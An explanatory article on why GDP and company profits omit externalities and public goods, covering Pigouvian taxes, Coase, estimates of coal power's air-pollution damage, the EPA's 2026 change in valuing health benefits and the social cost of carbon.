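# Unpriced social costs of technologies: what GDP and company accounts leave out, and how taxes and liability can charge for it

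## Why harms and public goods are missing from prices, profits and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces, usually measured over a quarter or a year. Reported economic growth is the growth in GDP after correcting for inflation. A company's profit is what it takes in from customers minus what it pays workers, suppliers, lenders and the tax office. Both GDP and profit are based on payments. If smoke from a power station gives someone asthma and nobody makes the owner pay for it, the asthma doesn't affect the owner's profit, and it may not affect GDP. Benefits that nobody pays for are left out too. A technology can therefore make money for its makers and add to GDP while leaving people worse off overall.

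Part of this argument is as old as the statistics. During the Depression the US Senate asked the Department of Commerce to estimate the nation's income, and the department brought in Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, to lead the work. The resulting report, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32*, went to the Senate in January 1934. Its best-known sentence, which the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* still quotes, is that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Kuznets reasoned that the total does not show how income is distributed or how hard or unpleasant it was to earn. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* collects the other warnings in his opening chapter: the total omitted unpaid work in the family and illegal trades such as bootlegging, a single definite number suggested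 a precision it did not have, and a 30 per cent fall in national income did not mean a 30 per cent fall in welfare.

The argument about harm to bystanders, which is not among these grounds, comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, and critics of technology companies now use it. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, said on the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026 that social media and AI cause "societal externalities" as well as environmental ones. He compared AI companies to banks in 2006, when a bank that avoided risky instruments lost business to the banks that used them. The government eventually had to rescue the banks. In his view, an AI company that holds back likewise loses to one that does not, while society carries the risk. In the essay *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, he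 describes how platforms earlier competed in the same way for users' time and made society more addicted and polarised.

Harris is talking about firms, while Krugman (2026) addresses GDP. In *Technology and Social Change*, he argues that new technology sometimes makes society worse off in important ways, and that its social effects can be profound even where the gain in GDP looks modest. His examples range from mechanised farming, which he thinks made Americans less healthy, to smartphones. How much damage social media or AI has done is an empirical question, but the argument that prices, profits and GDP leave out harms requires only that some harm falls on people who are not party to the sale.

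### How statisticians build GDP

A farmer sells wheat to a miller for 20, the miller sells flour to a baker for 50, and the baker sells bread to households for 90. Adding up the sales would give 160 and count the wheat three times. Statisticians therefore add up only each producer's value added. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, defines this as the value of output less intermediate consumption, which is the goods and services used up in production. The farmer adds 20 (if he buys nothing), the miller 30 and the baker 40, for a total of 90, the price of the bread. GDP is the total value added of all producers resident in the country, plus taxes and minus subsidies on products.

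GDP values most output at its market price. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, describes how output with no usable price is valued. Government services, and services that non-profit institutions give away or sell for a token sum, are valued at what they cost to produce. For some other things, statisticians record a transaction that did not take place and estimate its value. The largest such entry in the US accounts is the rent that homeowners would have received if they had let their homes to tenants. Without this entry, GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought the home they were renting. Statisticians make similar estimates for checking accounts and other bank services that have no explicit fee.

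GDP excludes housework, do-it-yourself repairs and the care of one's own family, although Conversable Economist (2017) put household production at about 23 per cent of US GDP. The exclusion is deliberate. The United Nations argues that this work involves no money and so has little bearing on inflation or recession, and that adding large invented values would obscure the figures that matter for both. It adds that anyone who cooks dinner at home would count as self-employed, which would make unemployment almost impossible by definition. J. Steven Landefeld, of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, traces the custom to practical difficulty and to Pigou, who advised limiting national income to market goods. Pigou acknowledged that, under this rule, national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper.

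Two further rules explain much of why pollution is missing from the accounts, though critics of GDP mention them less often than the omission of housework. First, the accounts mainly record transactions, and smoke that drifts across a fence is not a transaction. Second, an asset must have an owner who can benefit from it. A forest can appear on a balance sheet because a government can own it. The United Nations reasons that nobody can exercise ownership over the atmosphere or the high seas, so they are not assets, and when they deteriorate there is no entry from which to subtract the loss. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also leaves the destruction caused by natural disasters out of income and saving, because losing a house to a flood is not a transaction, but the house built to replace it counts as investment.

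### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory adds 100 of value a year and its smoke does 20 of harm, in an economy where everyone who wants work has it. The effect on GDP depends on whom the smoke reaches.

Suppose that it reaches a laundry, which must buy 20 more of soap to deliver the same clean sheets at the same price. The laundry's value added falls by 20. The soap maker sells 20 more to the laundry, but since no workers were idle, this is soap that households would otherwise have bought, and it has turned from a final good into an input. GDP ends up 20 lower than it would have been in clean air. The harm is in the figure, then, though it sits under laundries and nothing connects it to the factory. (If idle workers had made the extra soap, the soap maker's gain would have cancelled the laundry's loss and GDP would have stayed put.)

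If the smoke drifts over houses instead, people cough, shut their windows and enjoy their gardens less. Suppose they would pay 20 to be rid of it. No producer's sales or inputs have changed, so GDP is the same as it would be without the smoke.

Households may instead spend 20 on cleaning, air filters and cough medicine to counter the harm. Economists call this defensive spending, and all of it counts towards GDP as final consumption. If households cut other spending by 20 to pay for it, GDP stays the same and only its make-up changes. If they draw on their savings, and idle workers supply these goods and services, GDP rises by 20. The same harm can therefore lower GDP by 20, leave it unchanged or raise it by 20.

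The statisticians do not dispute any of this. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability* gives the example of a factory whose noise and fumes could go unmeasured if it pays no penalty, or could show up elsewhere as lower rents, higher health spending or lower productivity among the people nearby. GDP therefore already reflects some of the harm, and the popular claim that it ignores pollution is a little too strong. Anyone who wants to correct GDP by subtracting the damage first needs to find out how much of it the figure already reflects, or the laundry's 20 will be subtracted twice.

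In 1937, Kuznets went further and called for estimates that would remove whatever represented "dis-service rather than service", including all spending on armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the passage from Diane Coyle's history of GDP. Coyle argues that he lost because war was approaching, which made measuring welfare a peacetime luxury. The official *History of the NIPA's* supports her on the timing. The accounts began as a tool against the Depression, and America's entry into the war brought demand for figures for wartime planning, which had to include spending on armaments.

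There is also a respectable argument against Kuznets's proposal. The United Nations gives the example of a hard winter with an influenza epidemic. People spend more on heating and medicine, so GDP rises even though they feel worse off than the year before. Yet given the cold, they are better off with the heating than without it. The economist Stanley Lebergott took this side against Kuznets, William Nordhaus and James Tobin. According to Wesleyan Magazine's *A Sparkling Work of Scholarship* (2015), he could find no basis for excluding any element of national product, including defence and police, as adding nothing to welfare. It is also hard to know where to stop excluding things, because food could be called a defence against hunger just as heating is a defence against cold.

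Both sides seem partly right. The medicine is worth having, but the accounts leave out the illness that came before it. If the factory's neighbours spend 20 and this removes the whole nuisance, subtracting that 20 from GDP makes the right correction. If some nuisance remains, that should be subtracted too. But subtracting both the spending and the whole of the original harm would double-count the harm that the spending removed.

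### Externalities and public goods

Factory smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The factory's customers pay for its labour and coal but not for the damage to its neighbours' lungs, so the price is lower than the full cost of the goods and people buy more of them than they would if they paid that cost. External benefits have the opposite effect, so a beekeeper who is paid nothing when the bees pollinate the orchard next door will keep too few of them.

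Competition makes the problem worse than carelessness alone would. Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make and each unit does 30 of harm to bystanders, all of which a filter costing 10 a unit would prevent. The filter is worth fitting because it prevents more harm than it costs. But a firm that fits one has costs of 30 while its rivals have costs of 20, and customers who cannot see the difference will buy from the rivals. Even a conscientious owner can fit the filter only for as long as he is willing to lose money. Harris makes this point about banks and AI companies, and it applies most strongly where competition is fierce and products look alike. A firm with few rivals, or with customers who care how it behaves, is better able to bear the extra cost.

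Many of the losses that people call social costs are transfers from one group to another. When a new machine takes an old firm's customers, the firm's owners and workers lose, and nobody compensates them. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. If the rival's price falls from 10 to 8, sellers who must match it lose 2 on every unit they still sell, and the buyers gain the same 2. The losers may be poor and the winners rich, which is a good reason for a government to act, but the economy as a whole loses nothing. When smoke makes a neighbour ill, however, nobody receives what the neighbour loses. This distinction assumes that markets work well. Where workers cannot find new jobs, or a company has the power to set prices, price effects can also leave the economy as a whole worse off.

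Prices and profits also leave out the benefits of public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which people cannot easily be excluded. Suppose that spraying a marsh against mosquitoes costs 3,000 a year and is worth 5 to each of 1,000 households. The total benefit is 5,000, so the marsh should be sprayed. But no single household will pay 3,000 for it, and no company can sell it, because households that refuse to pay are protected anyway. A government can fund the spraying through taxes. Statisticians will then count it in GDP at its cost of 3,000, whether each household values it at 5, 50 or nothing.

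GDP also leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from ordinary goods beyond what they pay for them. The United Nations explains that estimating this surplus requires comparing a real situation with an imaginary one, whereas the accounts record the prices at which exchanges took place.

### Pigou's tax

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou proposed using a tax to include the harm in the price. The government taxes each unit of the harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Economists say that the tax internalises the harm, meaning that whoever causes it now pays for it and so takes it into account.

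Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The first unit is then worth nearly 100 to its buyer, and the hundredth is worth nothing. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 of harm to others. Assume for now that there is no filter to reduce the harm. Competition pushes the price down to 20, and people buy 80 units. But the full cost of a unit is 50, including the harm, and only the first 50 units are worth at least that much to their buyers. The last 30 units are worth 35 each on average, so producing them costs 1,500 and creates only 1,050 of value, a waste of 450. A tax of 30 per unit raises the price to 50, and people then buy only 50 units.

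| | No tax | Tax of 30 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 80 | 50 |
| Price | 20 | 50 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 1,250 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,500 |
| Harm to others | −2,400 | −1,500 |
| Net benefit | 800 | 1,250 |

More than half of the harm remains after the tax, because the first 50 units are worth having despite the harm they cause. The 1,500 in revenue goes to the treasury, and the bystanders receive some of it only if the government decides to give it to them. Buyers lose 1,950 of consumer surplus. They will notice this loss much sooner than the bystanders notice their gain of 900, which partly explains why such taxes are hard to pass.

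The tax reduces measured output of the product by 37.5 per cent, from 80 units to 50. The 30 units no longer made had used 600 of labour and materials. If these go into other goods worth 600, GDP at the old prices is unchanged, although people are 450 better off. If the labour stands idle instead, GDP falls by 600, and the gain of 450 becomes a loss unless the idle workers value their free time.

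A tax on the smoke achieves more than a tax on the product because it gives the firm a reason to fit the filter, which costs 10 a unit and stops all the smoke. The firm would owe a product tax of 30 a unit with or without the filter, but it can avoid a smoke tax of 30 by fitting one. The price then settles at 30, people buy 70 units, and the net benefit is 2,450, about twice what the tax on the product achieves.

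The result also depends on competition. A monopolist facing this demand would make only 40 units without any tax, fewer than the best number, because he restricts output to keep the price high. A tax of 30 would cut his output to 25 and reduce the net benefit from 1,200 to about 940. James Buchanan made this objection in 1969, and it is partly valid wherever the polluter is a company with few competitors.

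Setting the right tax also requires knowing that the harm is 30. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favour taxes that make companies bear the harm their AI causes, but they note that the harm may be difficult to measure, the burden may fall on someone other than the intended payer, and the activity may move to a place that does not tax it. Some harms, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for a tax because they concern people's rights. A tax set at the wrong rate can still help. In the example, any tax above zero and below 60 is better than no tax, and at 60 the loss from making too little equals the loss from making too much with no tax.

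### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. A factory's smoke hurts a nearby laundry, but banning the smoke would hurt the factory, and neither would be hurt if the laundry were somewhere else. He thought people should ask which harm is cheaper to avoid, rather than who caused it.

He then argued that where bargaining costs little, the parties will agree on the cheapest solution themselves. Suppose the smoke does 20 of harm to the laundry, and a filter would cost the factory 12. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, since that costs less than paying 20 in compensation. If the law lets the factory smoke, the laundry offers it between 12 and 20 to fit the filter. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it. Now suppose the laundry could dry its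 sheets indoors for 5. If the two businesses bargained, they would choose that option. If the factory instead faced a tax of 20, it would spend 12 on a filter to avoid the tax, and the two businesses together would be 7 poorer than they need be.

Coase's conclusion holds only when bargaining costs little, which is not the case for most of the harms that people worry about. If smoke affects 10,000 households instead of one laundry, each household has only a tiny stake, and somebody has to find them all and get their agreement. Clean air is also a public good, so each household does best to let the others pay. Coase accepted that government regulation could well improve matters when a nuisance, such as smoke, affects many people. But he argued that a market failure alone does not justify government action, because officials are expensive, make mistakes and come under political pressure. The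 comparison has to be between a faulty market and a faulty government, and sometimes the best choice is to put up with the smoke. Coase therefore qualifies Pigou's argument rather than refuting it. Before setting a tax, a government needs to know whether the victims could avoid the harm more cheaply than the polluter, and how much the tax would cost to run.

### The defence of GDP

Those who compile GDP answer most complaints about it by saying that it measures production and was never meant to measure anything else. The United Nations states that the rulebook does not present GDP as a preferred or appropriate measure of welfare, and that compilers routinely advise against using it as one. GDP works well for its own purpose. Policy Research in Macroeconomics gives the example of a £100 billion fall in GDP. If each pound of public spending raises GDP by £2.50, the government must spend £40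 billion to make up the loss. A total that combined wages and sales with unpriced effects such as coughing and garden views would not help a finance minister work out that sum.

On this view, the fault lies with people who use GDP to measure well-being. The national accounts also include figures for household income, saving and net worth, which the United Nations recommends for discussing well-being, and *Beyond GDP* (Johnston, 2026) likewise takes its indicators of social progress from the System of National Accounts. Blaming the users seems partly fair, but warnings have not stopped them. Kuznets gave his warning in 1934, and the United Nations concedes that governments and others still use GDP to judge how well off people are, and that critics blame this use for bad policy.

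The defence is also stronger for some omissions than for others. When smoke drifts over houses, the neighbours lose well-being but nobody's production changes, so a measure of production is right to leave the loss out. The treatment of defensive spending is harder to justify, because whether an air filter bought to keep out the smoke is an end product or a cost of running the factory is a question about production. If the laundry buys a disposable filter, statisticians treat it as an input and subtract it from the laundry's output. If the family next door buys the same filter because of the same smoke, statisticians count it as final output.

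## Coal power: subtracting air pollution from an industry's output

Coal-fired power stations sell electricity and release sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot. The people who breathe these pollutants are mostly in households, not firms, so GDP counts the electricity but misses nearly all of the harm. Correcting GDP requires estimating how much harm each industry causes. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) did this for about 820 American industries in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, using emissions from 2002. They multiplied each industry's emissions by the estimated harm per tonne and called the result gross external damages.

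A firm that sends waste to a landfill pays for the space, which lowers its value added, but it usually pays nothing to send waste up a chimney, so its value added comes out too high. Muller and colleagues correct this by subtracting the damage as if it were a disposal bill. If the firm already pays a pollution tax or buys permits, they first have to subtract that payment from the damage to avoid charging for the same pollution twice. American power stations received nearly all their sulphur permits free, so in 2002 this adjustment was almost nothing.

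### From the chimney to a damage figure

The calculation begins with the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) emissions inventory, which covers six pollutants from about 10,000 sources. Of these, 656 are large plants and the rest are county totals for sources such as traffic. A computer model then estimates how prevailing winds carry each pollutant across the country and how it reacts in the air. These reactions matter a great deal for coal, because sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate, a fine particle that can reach deep into the lungs.

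The model next multiplies the pollution in each county by the number of people living there, in 19 age groups. It uses medical studies to link this exposure to illness and death. The most important link is between fine particles and adult deaths, for which Muller and colleagues relied on a study led by the epidemiologist C. Arden Pope that followed a large sample of people in nearly 200 American cities.

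They converted deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which Thomas Schelling developed in 1968. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. Cropper and Park give an example in *Incorporating Air and Water Pollution into the National Income and Product Accounts*. If each of 10,000 people would pay $200 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. The EPA's figure comes mainly from the extra wages workers receive for more dangerous jobs.

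Muller and colleagues started with a value of $6 million per life, the average of 28 studies that the EPA had reviewed. They converted this into a value per year of life, about $265,000 for a 35-year-old man. They then valued each death by the years of life lost, discounting later years at 3 per cent. The death of someone with ten years left would be valued at roughly $2.3 million.

The last step finds the harm of a single tonne. The model calculates national damage from all emissions in 2002, then recalculates it with one more tonne of one pollutant at one source. The difference is the harm of that extra tonne, which becomes its price. Muller and colleagues repeated this for every pollutant at every source, which gave 60,000 prices. A tonne released upwind of a city has a much higher price than one released over empty country.

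Suppose a power station sells $50 million of electricity a year and buys $30 million of coal and other inputs, so its value added is $20 million. Suppose it also emits 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, every 500 tonnes cause one early death downwind, and the years of life lost in an average death are valued at $2.4 million. Each tonne then does $4,800 of damage, and the station's emissions do $48 million, which is 2.4 times its value added. Subtracting that damage gives an adjusted value added of minus $28 million.

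### Industries that did more damage than they added

For coal-fired power as a whole, Muller and colleagues estimated damage of $53.4 billion a year, in 2000 dollars. This was 2.2 times the industry's value added, which must therefore have been about $24 billion. No other industry did as much harm. Coal power alone accounted for more than a quarter of the $184 billion of air pollution damage from all American industries. (Carbon dioxide, which they priced separately, would have added about $15 billion.)

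Six other industries had damage clearly above their value added. Waste incinerators had the highest ratio of damage to value added, at 6.7, followed by oil-fired power stations at 5.1 and sewage treatment at 4.7. Stone quarries, marinas and a small branch of petroleum and coal manufacturing had ratios between 1.3 and 1.9. In most of the economy the ratio was much lower, at 0.01 for manufacturing as a whole and close to zero for finance.

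Deaths make up about 94 per cent of coal power's total pollution damage. Damage to crops, timber and buildings, which GDP already partly reflects, makes up less than 1 per cent. The risk of subtracting the same loss twice is therefore small, although GDP may already reflect some of the cost of illness through lost work.

The estimate of 2.2 depends heavily on a few assumptions. Muller and colleagues changed them one at a time and got the following results for coal. The dollar figures are calculated from the ratios.

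| Assumption | Damage as a multiple of value added | Damage ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.20 | 53 |
| Statistical life worth $2 million | 0.78 | 19 |
| Statistical life worth $10 million | 3.63 | 88 |
| Stronger link between fine particles and deaths | 4.83 | 117 |
| Every death worth $6 million, whatever the age | 5.63 | 137 |

The stronger link comes from a follow-up to a Harvard study of six cities, which found adult death rates almost three times as sensitive to fine particles as Pope's study did. The treatment of age matters even more, since most of the people whom air pollution kills are old. Valuing every death equally, instead of by the years of life lost, raises the total about two and a half times. Dividing the damage from deaths in the last row by $6 million gives roughly 22,000 early deaths a year from coal power.

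Each row changes only one assumption, so the range of 0.8 to 5.6 is not a statistical margin of error. Combining the stronger link with an equal value for every death would give a ratio of about 12. The ranking of industries changes much less, because the same assumptions raise or lower the figures for nearly all industries together. It is therefore safer to conclude that coal power was the country's most damaging industry than to rely on any particular ratio.

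### What a negative figure means

The *Executive Summary* of the 2011 paper rejects outright the idea that a negative adjusted value added is a case for closing the industry. The figure compares the industry as it stood, with the chimneys it had, to having no industry at all, and those are rarely the only choices.

Suppose the power station above installs a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur out of the smoke, and removes 9,000 of its 10,000 tonnes at a cost of $500 a tonne. The scrubber costs $4.5 million a year, which lowers value added to $15.5 million. The remaining 1,000 tonnes do $4.8 million of harm, so adjusted value added is $10.7 million. It was minus $28 million without the scrubber, and it would be zero if the station closed. Cleaning up the station is therefore the best of the three options, and closing it is better than leaving it as it is.

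There are other reasons not to close the industry. Value added leaves out consumer surplus, and people who lost their electricity would lose far more than they pay for it. Charging power stations for the damage would also raise the price of electricity, as Pigou's tax does, so the remaining stations would earn more per unit. The accounts also understate the benefit of sewage works and incinerators, because fees do not reflect what clean rivers and streets are worth. Muller and colleagues charged sewage works for their air pollution without crediting them for the water pollution they prevent.

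The negative figure means that one more unit of the industry's output, made in the usual way, costs society more than it brings in, assuming the extra unit resembles the average one. It doesn't show whether the industry emits too much. That depends on whether the last tonne emitted does more harm than it would cost to remove. An industry with a high ratio could already be doing everything worth doing about its smoke if further cleaning were very expensive.

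The comparison was possible for sulphur dioxide because power stations traded permits to emit it. A station will buy a permit only if removing a tonne would cost more, so the permit price is roughly the cost of removing the last tonne. Muller and colleagues found that, at most stations, the harm from the last tonne exceeded this price, which meant the government had issued too many permits. They estimated that issuing the right number would have cut the damage by about $30 billion a year and raised cleanup costs only slightly.

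### Growth before and after the Clean Air Act

In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which gave the federal government wide powers to limit air pollution. To show what has changed since then, Muller extended the single-year accounts over six decades. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* (2019) puts air pollution damage at roughly 30 per cent of output in the years after the Second World War and under 10 per cent in 2016.

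Subtracting the damage changes the growth rate as well as the level. Muller (2021), in *Augmenting National Income Statistics to Include Environmental Services*, reported that before 1970 damage grew by more than 4 per cent a year while GDP grew by 2 to 3 per cent. After the Act, damage fell by about 1 per cent a year while GDP grew by 2 per cent. Muller's adjusted measure, GDP minus damage, grew by under 2 per cent a year before 1970 and over 3 per cent after it, even though American GDP growth slowed. For example, suppose GDP is 100 and damage is 30, which leaves 70. If GDP grows by 2.5 per cent and damage by 4 per cent, the remainder rises by 1.9 per cent, to 71.3. At the later rates, it rises by 3.3 per cent, to 72.3.

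Reducing pollution adds less to adjusted growth when damage is a smaller share of GDP. If damage were only 10 per cent of GDP, the same growth rates would give adjusted growth of 2.3 per cent, not far above GDP's 2 per cent. The early part of the series deserves less confidence than the later part because rigorous measurement of emissions was only beginning around 1970.

GDP already reflects the cost of the Act but leaves out most of its benefit. A scrubber lowers the power station's value added, and GDP doesn't count the lives it saves. Muller (2024), in *Productivity and the Environmental Accounts*, put the cost of complying with the Act at over $1 trillion between 2000 and 2020. Economist Writing Every Day's *Has Economic Growth Really Slowed Since 1970?* (2021) fairly concludes that critics of regulation are partly right, because rules like these do reduce growth in measured GDP.

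It is harder to say how much of the improvement the Act caused. Damage began to fall just after it passed, which suggests an effect, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from shorter periods. In *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare* (2014), Muller found that total damage fell from $480 billion in 2002 to $350 billion in 2008, and that damage from utilities fell from 96 per cent of their value added to less than half. He attributed the steep cuts in power stations' sulphur and nitrogen emissions to regulation, though by 2008 a slowing economy was also reducing emissions. (His total for 2002 is far above the earlier $184 billion, but close to the $460 billion that Cropper and Park report when the 2011 method values every death equally.) Muller told Stanford University that cheaper and cleaner energy, the retirement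 of some heavy industry and the recession all contributed to the improvement from 2008 to 2014.

Cropper and Park cite estimates that damage from electric utilities kept falling, from $245 billion in 2010 to $133 billion in 2017, in 2014 dollars. In China and India, however, Muller found that damage rose fast enough between 1998 and 2018 to make adjusted growth as much as one percentage point a year lower than GDP growth. In a 2026 working paper, he applied the method to the electricity that data centres use.

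### Whether a death can have a price

Nearly all of these results depend on a price for deaths, and many people think, with some reason, that any such price is arbitrary. Raising the value of a statistical life from $2 million to $10 million raises coal's ratio from below 1 to above 3.6, and reasonable people can defend either dollar figure. Cropper and Park add that the wages of people who take dangerous jobs may be a poor measure of how much everyone else minds danger. They also object that a death's value covers all the years the person would have lived, so subtracting it from GDP mixes a lifetime's loss with a single year's output.

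Still, the figure reflects choices people make when they accept a risky job or pay more for a safer car, and economists keep testing it. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, cites a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that compared 277 such studies from 49 countries.

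On the other baseline assumptions, coal's damage exceeds its value added whenever a statistical life is worth more than about $2.6 million. Someone who prefers $2 million can therefore reasonably deny that coal power did more harm than the value it added. The case for the scrubber holds at a much lower figure, because it removes 500 tonnes, and so prevents one death, for $250,000. Anyone who refuses to fit it on grounds of cost is implicitly valuing a life at less than that.

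Defenders of the method often reply that leaving deaths out prices them at zero. This is true of GDP, since statisticians subtract nothing for deaths. It is not necessarily true of regulation, because officials can weigh deaths against costs without converting them to a common unit, though they still need a tally of the deaths.

### The EPA since January 2026

For decades the EPA put a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its air rules would prevent. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, the two pollutants whose reduction had accounted for most of the benefits in its analyses. The agency announced this in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines (EPA, 2026). According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the same language will apply to every proposal from the agency's air office.

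The agency mainly objects that single figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It also doubts the estimates of harm where air already meets the national standards, and it objects to using one national average value per ton of emissions, since the harm per ton varies by place. It plans to keep reporting emissions and to resume valuing them in dollars once it trusts the models. A spokesperson told Axios that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

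The complaint about national averages is valid, and it is why Muller and colleagues calculated a separate price for every source. But it applies even more strongly to reporting emissions alone, because, as Muller pointed out in 2014, a total of tons counts a ton over a city the same as a ton over a desert. If emissions fall in cities and rise by more in the countryside, the total goes up even though the harm may go down.

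On the other two points, Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had for decades published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central figures. It adds that expert panels have repeatedly found no level of fine particles below which the risk of death disappears. The national standards reflect a policy judgement, and air that meets them can still do harm. The institute also notes that the EPA still states costs in dollars, although they are uncertain too.

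The turbine analysis estimates that the rule will save industry a net $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. It also lists changes in nitrogen oxides, from a possible increase of 88 US tons in 2027 to a possible cut of 296 tons in 2032, and a small rise in ammonia, but it gives no number of deaths or illnesses. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the overall effect on health over the eight years is good or bad, or whether it is larger or smaller than the savings. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that the agency had estimated health benefits of $27 million to $92 million a year for a 2024 version of the turbine standards.

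The courts may not force a return to the old practice. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule governs how it does so, according to a summary of the interview by his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

The federal government now faces much larger decisions than the turbine rule. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through added air pollution, on top of the harm to the climate.

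## Carbon dioxide: estimating the harm of a tonne and taxing it

Unlike sulphur dioxide, carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A single price can therefore replace the 60,000 prices that Muller and colleagues needed for air pollution. But carbon dioxide also warms the planet for centuries, so that price has to include harm to people in every country, many of whom are not yet born. Economists call it the social cost of carbon, the estimated present value of all the harm that one more tonne does.

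### From a tonne to a dollar figure

The calculation has four steps, which the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes in detail. The agency's economists start from projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300, and add an extra tonne of carbon dioxide in one year. They then use a climate model to estimate how much that tonne would warm each later year. Next, they put a money value on the effects of the warming, such as deaths, poorer harvests and flooded property, and subtract any gains. Finally, they discount each year's damage to its value today and add up the results.

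Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A trillion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. If world output is $100 trillion a year and each degree of warming costs 2 per cent of it, a degree costs $2 trillion a year and a tonne costs 90 cents a year. If that annual cost grows with the economy at 1 per cent a year and continues forever, its present value at a discount rate of 2 per cent is $90, which is $0.90 divided by 0.01, the difference between the two rates. Other assumptions give very different answers.

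| Output lost per degree | Discount rate 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $45 | $90 | $180 |
| 3 per cent | $68 | $135 | $270 |
| 20 per cent | $450 | $900 | $1,800 |

The real models are far more detailed, but much of the disagreement between published estimates comes down to the same two choices.

### What discounting does

At 3 per cent interest, 52 invested today grows to 1,000 in a century, so damage of 1,000 a century from now is worth about 52 today. The same damage is worth about 138 today at 2 per cent and 226 at 1.5 per cent, but just over 1 at 7 per cent, the rate American rules long prescribed for ordinary regulations.

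One reason to discount is that people will probably be richer in future, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The other is impatience. In a formula from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, the discount rate equals the rate of impatience plus the product of the growth rate of consumption and a multiplier for how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 0.2 per cent, growth at 1.5 per cent and a multiplier of 1.24, the rate is about 2.1 per cent. Ramsey thought it indefensible to count people's enjoyment for less merely because it comes later.

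Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, agreed with him and used a rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus preferred higher rates, closer to what investors earn. If other investments return 5 per cent, he reasoned, future people would gain more from them than from a climate policy that returns 2 per cent. This is a good argument if somebody makes the other investments and leaves the proceeds to the people whom warming harms, but no government has set up a fund to do this. The case for a rate near 2 per cent doesn't depend on who is right, however. The EPA took its starting rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent from market interest rates, which had fallen a long way since the US government chose 3 per cent in 2003.

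### Estimates from $51 to over $1,200

Using a discount rate of 2 per cent, the EPA put the harm of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, in 2020 dollars, rising to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030. For 2020 emissions, its estimate was $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. The previous official value was $51, at 3 per cent. The lower discount rate explains only part of the increase, because at 2.5 per cent the old models gave $76 and the new ones $120. The rest comes from newer projections, climate science and evidence on damage.

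The EPA thinks its figure is probably too low, because it leaves out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, ocean acidification, and the possibility that warming causes an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. But updating an estimate can also lower it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports on a study by Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. They added $41 a tonne for work lost to heat, with a range of $1 to $108, but newer evidence on farming cut the harm to agriculture from $95 to $29. Their total for 2025 emissions fell from $204 to $179 a tonne. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, pooled published estimates, corrected their assumptions about damage, discounting and risk, and got higher values than those in the literature.

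*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) puts the harm much higher, at more than $1,200 a tonne. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in unusually hot years with its output in other years, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower output by 1 to 3 per cent. To isolate the effect of local heat, those studies remove everything that affects all countries in the same year, including changes in the global climate. Bilal and Känzig studied those global changes by relating output in 173 countries since 1960, and in 43 countries since 1860, to irregular movements in the world's average temperature. They concluded that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower world GDP by more than 20 per cent. About half of the effect came through extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which depend heavily on ocean temperatures. When they ran their model with local temperatures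 instead, they got $149 a tonne, so using global temperature accounts for nearly all of the difference from the lower estimates.

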